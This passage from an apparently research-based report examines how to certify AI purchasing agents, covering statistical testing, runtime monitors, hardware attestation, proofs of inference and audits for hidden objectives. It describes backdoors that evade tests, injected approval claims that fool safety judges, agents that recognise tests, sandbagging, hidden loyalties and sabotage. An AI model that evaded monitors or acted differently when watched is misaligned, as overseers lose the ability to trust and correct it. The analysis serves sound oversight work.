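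The proof relies on the fact that a transformer whose size grows only modestly with *N* can count up to 2^(2^*N*), and the shortest input it accepts can be about that long. That is about four billion symbols for *N* = 5, and a 309-digit number of symbols for *N* = 10. An agent in use has a maximum input length, which excludes the longest of these inputs, but the emails that fit are still far too numerous to try one by one.

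Determining exactly whether an agent is safe may be no easier when a small error rate is allowed. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety also hold when some errors are acceptable. Even if this is right, a certifier can still estimate an average failure rate by sampling. The estimate has a margin of error and can't guarantee how the agent will behave on any single input, but it doesn't require solving the exact problem.

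These worst-case results all show that, given standard assumptions, no efficient method works for every network. Großmann accepts that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify. The manufacturer needs to verify only one agent, but it has no reason to think its model is one of the easy cases, and a developer might even have made it a hard one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find.

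### What a clean test record shows

When a proof is out of reach, the certifier can run the agent many times and count the failures. Suppose the manufacturer's agent completes *n* independent test purchases, from first email to payment, without breaking a rule. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

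(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. Even if a surgeon's first 30 patients had no complications from an operation, the data are still compatible with a complication rate of up to about 10%.

The purchasing agent makes 2,400 payments a year. The last two columns show how many violations a year would occur if the true rate equaled the bound.

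| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 24 | 240,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.4 | 24,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0024 | 24 |

So even a substantial audit of 3,000 trials with no violations can't rule out 2.4 violations a year by this agent, or 24,000 a year by 10,000 agents like it. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 purchases would pass all 3,000 trials about 74% of the time, and its record would then be identical to that of an agent that never fails.

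Bounding the violation rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a violation. The manufacturer's agent would take 1,250 years to make that many payments, but 10,000 such agents would make them in about six and a half weeks. Pooled records from real use could support much stronger claims than a laboratory test if somebody checks each purchase for violations. Software can check purchases against the supplier list, but checking the honesty rule would require a judgment on each of three million negotiations.

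The trials also have to be independent. If an auditor writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, the agent may do much the same thing in every repetition. In the worst case, the 3,000 runs count as only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. Deployed agents that share a model raise a similar problem, because a weakness in one is likely to be present in all of them.

Certifiers can also make the bound higher than necessary by adding up separate bounds for each rule. Suppose an auditor checks all four rules in the same 3,000 purchases and finds no violations. Adding the four bounds of 0.1% gives 0.4%, but since no purchase broke any rule, the bound for all four rules together is still 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds can compound their pessimism.

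Strictly, the count goes back to zero when the developer replaces the model. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for a Bayesian approach, which combines the clean record with whatever else is known. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which made false statements in four of 500 test negotiations, is replaced by one that completes 3,000 without any. An auditor who gives the old result full weight would estimate a rate of 4 in 3,500, or 0.11%, slightly above the rule of three's upper bound of 0.1%. An auditor who thinks the two models have little in common would give the old result less weight and get a lower figure. The estimate therefore depends on how similar the auditor judges the models to be, and a certificate that uses this method should state that judgment.

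### When the bound no longer applies

The rule of three assumes that the test purchases are a random sample of the purchases the agent will make later. This assumption is reasonable for surgical patients but less so for purchases, because suppliers write the emails that the agent reads and some of them would profit from its mistakes.

Suppose one quotation in a million contains a phrase that makes the agent ignore its policy. A test with 3,000 random quotations has about a 0.3% chance of including the phrase. But a supplier who discovers it can put it in every quotation. The failure rate in that supplier's deals then rises from one in a million to 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed and the original test may have been run honestly.

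Ray measured a similar effect on language models that judge whether to block an agent's action. Ray added a 16-token passage (a token is a word or part of a word) claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested, even though Ray chose the passage in advance instead of searching for the most effective one. The experiment used only 35 harmful instructions and one fixed blocking threshold, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

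Ray also derives a formula for what remains of a guarantee under attack. Suppose a judge's certificate limits the chance of an unsafe episode to δ in ordinary use, an episode has *H* steps, and an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by at most η at each step. Then

chance of an unsafe episode ≤ δ + *H* × η

If δ is 5%, η is one percentage point and there are 20 steps, the limit rises to 25%. If η is 20 points instead, the formula gives more than 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. A certifier who could prove that η is small could compensate with a stricter threshold. But testing particular attacks gives only a lower bound on η, and the certifier needs an upper bound.

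An auditor can hire people to attack the agent, which gives better evidence about attacks than random quotations do. But if 3,000 of their attempts fail, the 0.1% bound covers only attackers who choose their methods in the same way. It does not cover a supplier with more time or a new idea. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for evidence about behaviour that adversarial users, changed conditions or the system itself might bring out in circumstances absent from the evaluation. Testing more routine purchases cannot provide that evidence.

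The bound also fails if the agent can tell a test from real use, as some models apparently can. An agent that stays honest whenever it recognises a test, but deceives suppliers in 5% of real negotiations, would pass all the recognisable tests it was given, whether there were 3,000 or three million. More trials of the same kind don't help, because they measure the agent's behaviour only in conditions where it behaves well.

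### What a monitor can enforce without trusting the agent

Schneider studied monitors that check a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose breach happens at a definite step and can't be undone by anything that follows. A spending cap is one such rule.

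Rice's theorem is no obstacle here because the monitor never has to predict the program's behaviour. It decides only whether to allow the next step, based on that step and what has happened so far. The same cap would apply whatever the program's aims, whether the agent was loyal, hijacked or carrying a hidden backdoor.

To enforce the $2,000 sign-off rule, the monitor has to store approvals. When the finance director approves a payment of $3,600 to a supplier, the monitor records the approval. When the agent requests that payment, the monitor allows it and deletes the record so that the agent can't use the same approval twice. For the supplier rule, the monitor only needs to store the list of approved suppliers.

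Schneider also showed that monitors can be combined. If one enforces the supplier rule and another the sign-off rule, a payment has to pass both. This is safer than the arrangement in *AESP*, where a payment can go through if it satisfies any one of several policies.

Ray extends this analysis to agents that call outside tools. A daily cap for each recipient, for example, needs one counter per recipient per day and a clock that the agent can't change, since a false date would give the agent a new allowance. Ray also finds that simpler rules are easier to analyse. If the counters only go up, software can work out in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything, although the calculation may be long. If the rules can use two counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, no procedure can always work this out. A budget that grows again after a refund uses such a counter. The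 monitor could still apply each rule correctly, but the firm might not be able to work out in advance whether a rule could ever take effect.

The guarantee depends on three conditions that Schneider sets out:

- The monitor sees every relevant step.
- The program can't tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor is able to stop the step.

If a supplier's website has stored the firm's card number, the agent may be able to buy there without sending a request to the wallet, in which case the first condition fails. Schneider notes that a system may offer many ways to perform the same action, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all.

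The third condition fails more often than one might expect. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor controls from those it can only observe. If the manufacturer has authorised a supplier to collect money by direct debit, the monitor may learn of a collection only afterwards. It can't prevent that payment from exceeding the monthly budget, but it can block the agent's own payments for the rest of the month. Deadlines are a clearer example, because no monitor can stop time from passing. A rule that goods must arrive within three days of an order is therefore unenforceable in this sense, even though a breach would be obvious on the fourth day.

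For the same reason, no monitor can guarantee that the manufacturer gets what it pays for. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from stopping without providing it. Ray gives a similar example, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A mechanism that holds back the payment until the confirmation arrives could enforce this rule, and an escrow account works in much the same way. But escrow changes how the firm pays, and suppliers would have to agree to it.

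The rule "never deceive a supplier" is the most awkward of the four. A lie happens at a definite step, when the agent sends the message, so a monitor with a perfect lie detector could enforce the rule. Real detectors make mistakes, so the firm would have to choose between missing lies and blocking honest messages.

Ray's experiments, which concern harmful instructions rather than lies, suggest how serious the drawbacks of that choice can be. When Ray set thresholds meant to limit missed violations to 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything. This is partly because only half of the 35 harmful examples were available for setting each threshold, too few to support a 5% limit for any judge. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

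Ray then had judges screen a working agent's actions and ran 949 episodes under each condition. One judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more permissive judge blocked 12% of actions and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction too small to rule out chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, the permissive judge prevented 29 attacks, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. Because an agent may try something else after a refusal, a certifier can't determine how well a judge will perform by running it on old logs.

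The manufacturer could replace the honesty rule with a stricter one that needs no judgment. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the one intended, but that this blocks some acceptable behaviour. For instance, the manufacturer might let the agent send only a form with a quantity, an offered price and a delivery date. The agent could then no longer invent a competitor's quote, because the form has no place for one. It also couldn't mention a real quote, explain an unusual order or apologise for a late payment, and it would probably negotiate worse deals.

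"Seek the best value for the firm" is even harder to verify, because whether a purchase was good value depends on the alternatives the agent passed over. Schneider describes a similar difficulty with rules against leaking information. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, so a record of a single run can't show whether the program leaked it. Likewise, detecting that the purchasing agent secretly prefers one supplier requires knowing what it would have done with the same quotations under different supplier names.

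A monitor could enforce a substitute rule, such as refusing any payment more than 5% above the lowest of three logged quotations. This would limit some losses, but the agent would still choose which three suppliers to ask. An auditor could learn more by giving copies of the agent the same quotations with the suppliers' names swapped. Like other tests, this one is subject to sampling error and the risk that the agent recognises that it is being tested.

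## Prototypes that prove which software ran

A monitor in front of the wallet can enforce the manufacturer's supplier list and sign-off rule, but a bank or supplier can't see whether the manufacturer is running it. The manufacturer might have switched the monitor off, or changed a line of its code so that some payments skip the checks. Hardware attestation gives outsiders evidence of which program ran on a machine they can't inspect.

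### How hardware attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also known as an enclave, is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change, even with full control of the operating system. Suppose the manufacturer runs its payment monitor in an enclave and the bank wants proof. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the elements of the usual procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

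1. The manufacturer loads the monitor into the enclave, and the platform computes a hash of the exact program. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The bank sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs a document containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's public encryption key. The signature traces back to the chip's vendor.
4. The bank checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it trusts.

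The random number prevents the manufacturer from reusing an attestation made before it altered the monitor. The encryption key ties the attestation to the current connection, so the manufacturer cannot forward a genuine attestation from one machine while sending payments from another.

The bank has to trust the vendor, the vendor's signing keys and its own verification software. Xie and colleagues write that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity", so a matching hash is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. Any update changes the hash, so the bank would have to approve each new version.

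Stored data needs separate protection. If the monitor saves the month's running total to disk, the owner might restore last week's copy, which is just as genuine as the current one. The agent could then spend part of its $10,000 budget twice, and the bank would still see the right measurement.

In 2025, researchers broke the hardware guarantees with physical attacks. Intel and AMD responded that such attacks fall outside their products' threat models, and Xie and colleagues also exclude them from their analysis. This exclusion is serious if the manufacturer keeps the machine in its own office, because the party the bank distrusts then has physical access to the chip. If the enclave runs in a cloud data centre, the cloud company has that access instead.

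### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is separate software that checks or blocks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to prove that a particular guardrail was running when an agent wrote a reply. The developer can keep the agent's instructions secret, because only the guardrail and a wrapper program around it have to be public and included in the measurement. The developer then loads the private agent, and the wrapper passes its messages and any tool calls through the guardrail. The attestation contains the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply, so the user can check that it belongs to that exchange.

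The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test it, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed in all 210 trials. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the tests mainly show that the team implemented them correctly.

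The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. In one test, an average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole operating environment in memory and so needs a larger machine. At the higher rate, the machine costs about $140 a month, or 70 cents for each of the manufacturer's 200 payments.

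The more serious limitation is the guardrail itself. The prototype's content filter, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe content (recall 0.54), and 41% of the content it flagged was safe (precision 0.59). Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also search for harmful replies that it misses and present a valid proof with each one. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might also bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions.

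The method looks much better suited to the manufacturer's supplier list and $2,000 sign-off rule, which software can apply without guessing. The manufacturer could keep the wallet's key inside the enclave, where the measured program would sign only payments that pass both rules. The agent would then have no other way to pay from that wallet, and the bank could verify this. *AESP* instead assumes the owner has installed its signing software properly. For the rule against deceiving suppliers, the bank would learn only that a fallible filter had checked the messages.

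### Tying an audit to the model in use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for both the audit and the later service to prevent an old audit result from being applied to a replacement model.

For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program to the result. Neither side sees the other's material, so the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot train it on the questions.

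When a customer uses the model later, a second enclave compares the model's hash with the published record and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result. If the developer of the purchasing agent's model installed a new version in March, the old audit result would not attach to the new version's replies. The attestation does not show whether the audit was any good.

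The prototype used a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits (stored less precisely to save memory). It ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. If an auditor ran 3,000 test purchases and the model wrote 2,000 tokens in each, the audit would cost only about $350 but take 38 days.

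Enclaves on GPUs should remove most of this overhead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues ran another Llama model of the same size on a single Nvidia H100 with and without its TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time but by only 3% with 64 at once. However, the largest models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's TEE supported only one.

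The design also lets a developer audit a quantised model and deploy the full one. An attestation can prove that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the quantised model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam and the full model scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. For a purchasing agent, the measurement would also have to cover the agent's instructions and tools.

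### Agents that use another company's model

Most of this assumes that whoever runs the agent also has a copy of the model. Many agents instead send each request over the internet, through an API, to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An enclave can then prove which program sent the request, but the model runs outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues' prototype used outside APIs for both the agent's model and the content filter. Its attestation covers the code that calls the filter, but the user has to trust another company to run the filter correctly.

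*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, VET, for proving as much as possible about an agent without trusting its host, the party that runs it. Developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In VET, a public document lists the agent's parts and the kind of proof required for each. Self-hosted models could use enclaves or mathematical proofs. For API calls that involve secrets, Grigor and colleagues favour Web Proofs, in which a notary helps certify what passed over the encrypted connection. The host can then show, without revealing its access key, that a reply came from the model company's server. A call with a Web Proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. For public data such as price feeds, they use a relay inside an enclave, which adds less overhead. They combined the two methods in a trading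 agent that produces a proof for each decision.

VET treats the outside companies as trusted. A Web Proof can show that a reply came from a company's server, but not which model the server used. Similarly, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that proving a weather report came from a particular website doesn't make the report correct.

The host can also choose which outputs to release. The manufacturer could run its agent five times on the same quotations and use only the answer that favoured a friend's company, and that answer could still carry a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this and describe full independence from the host as a goal they have not reached.

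Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model companies and handles the billing. The router can read and change everything that passes through it, including the payee in a payment instruction. Xie and colleagues moved the part that relays messages, 851 lines of code, into an enclave. The agent's computer sends nothing until it has verified the enclave's attestation. This router blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against an ordinary one, and it added about six milliseconds per request. It protects messages on their way to and from the model company, but Xie and colleagues assume that the company itself is honest.

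The model company could sign its replies too. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that links each request to its reply, so the customer can detect later changes. Guan says the signature doesn't prove which model parameters the company used or rule out hidden instructions.

### Detecting a substituted model

A company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly using a smaller or quantised one. Guan cites an audit of unofficial APIs in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. The manufacturer could therefore pay for the model its auditor tested while its agent runs on a different one.

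Cai and colleagues tested whether customers could detect this from the replies. They trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantised versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model about its size or quantisation gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Benchmarks were not much better, since one Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on the general knowledge exam and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

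A dishonest provider can make detection harder still by using the cheap model for only some requests. When 20% of replies came from the substitute, a statistical test comparing output samples did no better than chance. The provider can also recognise common test questions and send those to the genuine model. An auditor who relies on a published benchmark would then miss the substitute that customers receive.

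The strongest software test that Cai and colleagues found compares the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It requires a trusted copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have, and many providers don't reveal the probabilities. Even the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different hardware. Cai and colleagues conclude that trusted execution environments are the most robust solution and that the main barrier is getting providers to adopt them.

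### Mathematical proofs of a model's output

A provider can also prove which model it used without special hardware. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's parameters. For each reply, it computes a proof that a model with those parameters produces that output from that prompt. The customer can check the proof against the commitment without a copy of the model. If the proof also reveals nothing about the parameters, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

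These proofs have become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that handles about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves longer texts but does not hide the parameters. The table compares the two with zkLLM, an older system whose figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

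| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 s per inference | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 17 s | 19 s |
| Hides the parameters | Yes | Yes | No |

Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so FlashProve's task is smaller than it looks from the total. FlashProve works only with models that, like Maverick, use just some of their parameters for each token.

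Generating the proofs still takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times, but compares against a different system for running the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

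In absolute terms the cost may be acceptable. Solberg estimates that a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If each of the manufacturer's purchases took ten such requests, the proofs would cost 64 cents per purchase, or $128 a month. They would also take about 15 minutes of computing per purchase, which is fine for ordering machine parts but too slow for trading.

Some methods need less computation but check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the provider commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals selected paths through the network. The customer can check these paths in about 12 milliseconds, but this is closer to a spot check than to a proof of the entire computation.

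The length limit is probably a bigger obstacle than cost for purchasing agents. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which may not be enough for the firm's policy and a single supplier's email. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's parameters. At 2,000 requests a month, the manufacturer alone would reach that number in ten months. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable only for models whose parameters are already public.

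Both systems also require the provider to run a modified model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests being processed. A proof needs exact results, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to integer arithmetic. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If such differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. This fits Ticong's report in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the integer model's first choice at every token.

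An integer version of a model can choose different words from the original without behaving worse. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on the general knowledge exam. Still, an auditor certifying the model that customers will use should test the integer version. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services.

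### Attempts to attest properties and behaviour

All the methods so far identify software or a model's output, and somebody still has to work out what that software will do. Researchers have tried to attest more useful facts since at least 2004, when some proposed property-based attestation. In this scheme, a trusted third party examines software configurations and certifies those with a particular property, and a machine then proves that its configuration is one of them. A bank could therefore accept several versions of a payment monitor without tracking each hash. The hardware still measures code, however, and the claim about the property depends on the third party's judgment.

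In semantic remote attestation, which Haldar, Chandra and Franz also proposed in 2004, a trusted virtual machine (software that runs other programs) examines the program it is running and reports on properties of its code and execution. This can establish facts that a hash of the program can't, but only for properties that software can check, perhaps including "never connects to an unapproved server".

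Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, apply the idea to AI agents on shared computing clusters. Their system is meant to catch agents that have valid credentials but are under an attacker's control after a prompt injection. It records which files an agent opens, how much data it reads and writes, which servers it contacts and which programs it starts. Every second, it signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with a list of what the agent's task allows. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another then reads. Depending on the violation, the system can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend it or shut it down.

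The system was tested three times on each of four kinds of attack and detected every one, with a median detection time of half a second. It raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. In a controlled comparison, the constraints alone caught three of the four attacks. Catching the fourth required a list of known attack patterns, which Li and colleagues describe as optional.

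"Behavioural attestation" records what an agent has done and checks this against written limits, but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee it does give is only as good as those limits. It also depends on an uncompromised operating system. On a cluster, the attacks leaked about 50 to 520 bytes before detection, which may be tolerable. But the purchasing agent could send an irreversible payment during the half-second delay, so the manufacturer would still need a monitor that blocks payments before they leave the wallet. The system also would not detect a lie to a supplier, because an email containing a lie uses the same programs and servers as an honest one.

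### How agents respond to attestations

Agents that negotiate with each other may have to decide how much to trust an attestation. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, studied a related decision, in which an agent selling an invention receives evidence about its own environment and has to decide how much to tell the buyer's agent. The intended setting is an NDAI zone, where both agents run in an enclave that deletes everything if they fail to reach a deal. The seller can then safely reveal the invention if the enclave is genuine.

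Bottazzi and Park ran 2,000 trials with ten models and ten inventions. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

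All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A successful attestation had little effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it from 0.57 to 0.16. On average, the bare claim had a larger effect than adding a successful attestation to it, which is worrying because anybody can type such a claim into a message.

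No agent in the study ran in a real enclave. The attestation tool returned only "true" or "false", so the models never had to judge whether an attestation was genuine. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, since an agent might withhold details as a bargaining tactic.

A firm can avoid much of this problem by not letting the model make the decision. Ordinary software can check the signature and the measurement, and release confidential information to the purchasing agent only if both are correct. If either is wrong, the supplier's agent can't persuade the purchasing agent to reveal a price limit, because the purchasing agent never received one. Xie and colleagues' router uses the same kind of check before the client sends any data.

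## Experiments on auditing a model's behaviour and aims

An attestation can't show what a model aims at, so auditors have to find out by other means. To measure how well they do this, researchers train a hidden objective into a model, give the model to people or software without disclosing the objective, and count how often they find it. A certifier who examines a real purchasing agent has no known answer to check the findings against.

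### Searching for a planted objective

An audit depends heavily on what the auditor may examine. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) divides auditing methods into searching the training data, conversing with the model, and studying its parameters and internal activity. An auditor hired by the manufacturer could probably only converse with the agent, since another company usually owns the model and the training data.

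In an early auditing experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. With only four teams, the general success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions, while methods that read the model's internal activity could recover the objective.

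Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with software so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One behaviour was constant flattery. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company, which is closer to how a purchasing agent might favour one supplier. They planted each behaviour in four copies, making 56 models in total. The four copies differed in how the team planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess to it.

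The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how often audits succeeded with ordinary chat alone and with four of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
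| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Adjusting models to be more honest backfired because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then followed false leads. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

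If each audit had an independent 22% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour about 71% of the time. But the chances differ greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but on one model it found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16. An auditor that repeats the same method may therefore keep missing the same fault. The favouritism towards one company was also hard to find through chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another, because the models invented users from the favoured company.

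Every model in AuditBench has something for the auditor to find, so the results don't show how often the auditor would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means performing badly on a test to conceal one's abilities. Of the five models in the main game, two sandbagged and three did not, although the opposing team had given some of them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

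After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

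Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at the AI company Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but the averages did not show it. A certificate that gives only an average score could omit the same evidence.

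The human auditor worked for Anthropic, so this was not an independent audit in the sense used here. Anthropic audits its own models in a similar way. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4 that looked for flattery and hidden goals, among other things.

Hidden favouritism is probably the most important case for the purchasing agent. Lamerton and Roger found that conversation-only audits never detected a narrow hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, and rarely did even then. Checking the training data worked better, though the study's samples were small. The manufacturer's auditor has one advantage, because the list of approved suppliers includes most of the likely favourites.

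### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted objectives are easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) found some support for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, where they trained 61 small models with seven methods. Mixing the planted behaviour into a model's ordinary training often made it harder to detect from the model's internal activity. If the suspicion is right, success rates from less realistic experiments are too optimistic.

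Other evidence suggests that auditing methods might look worse on damaged test models than they would on healthy ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 published models that had rules planted in them and found that their conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score. In another set of 19 models, one method of reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Taylor and colleagues also note that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than models that reason their way to it, whose reasoning could give them away.

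These errors bias the result in different directions and nobody has measured their net effect, so the 58% from AuditBench can't be taken as the chance that an audit would find a real agent's hidden aim. Even if it could, the value of a clean audit would also depend on how many agents have hidden aims and how often audits accuse harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 purchasing agents have a hidden aim, and that an audit catches 58% of these but also accuses 10% of the harmless agents. About 6 of the 10 would fail and 4 would pass, along with 891 harmless agents. A pass would therefore lower the chance of a hidden aim from 1% to about 0.5%. The audit would also fail 99 harmless agents, so about 94% of its accusations would be wrong.

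### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort an audit even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose an agent breaks its policy in a fraction *p* of real negotiations, recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor then measures

observed failure rate = (1 − *a*) × *p*

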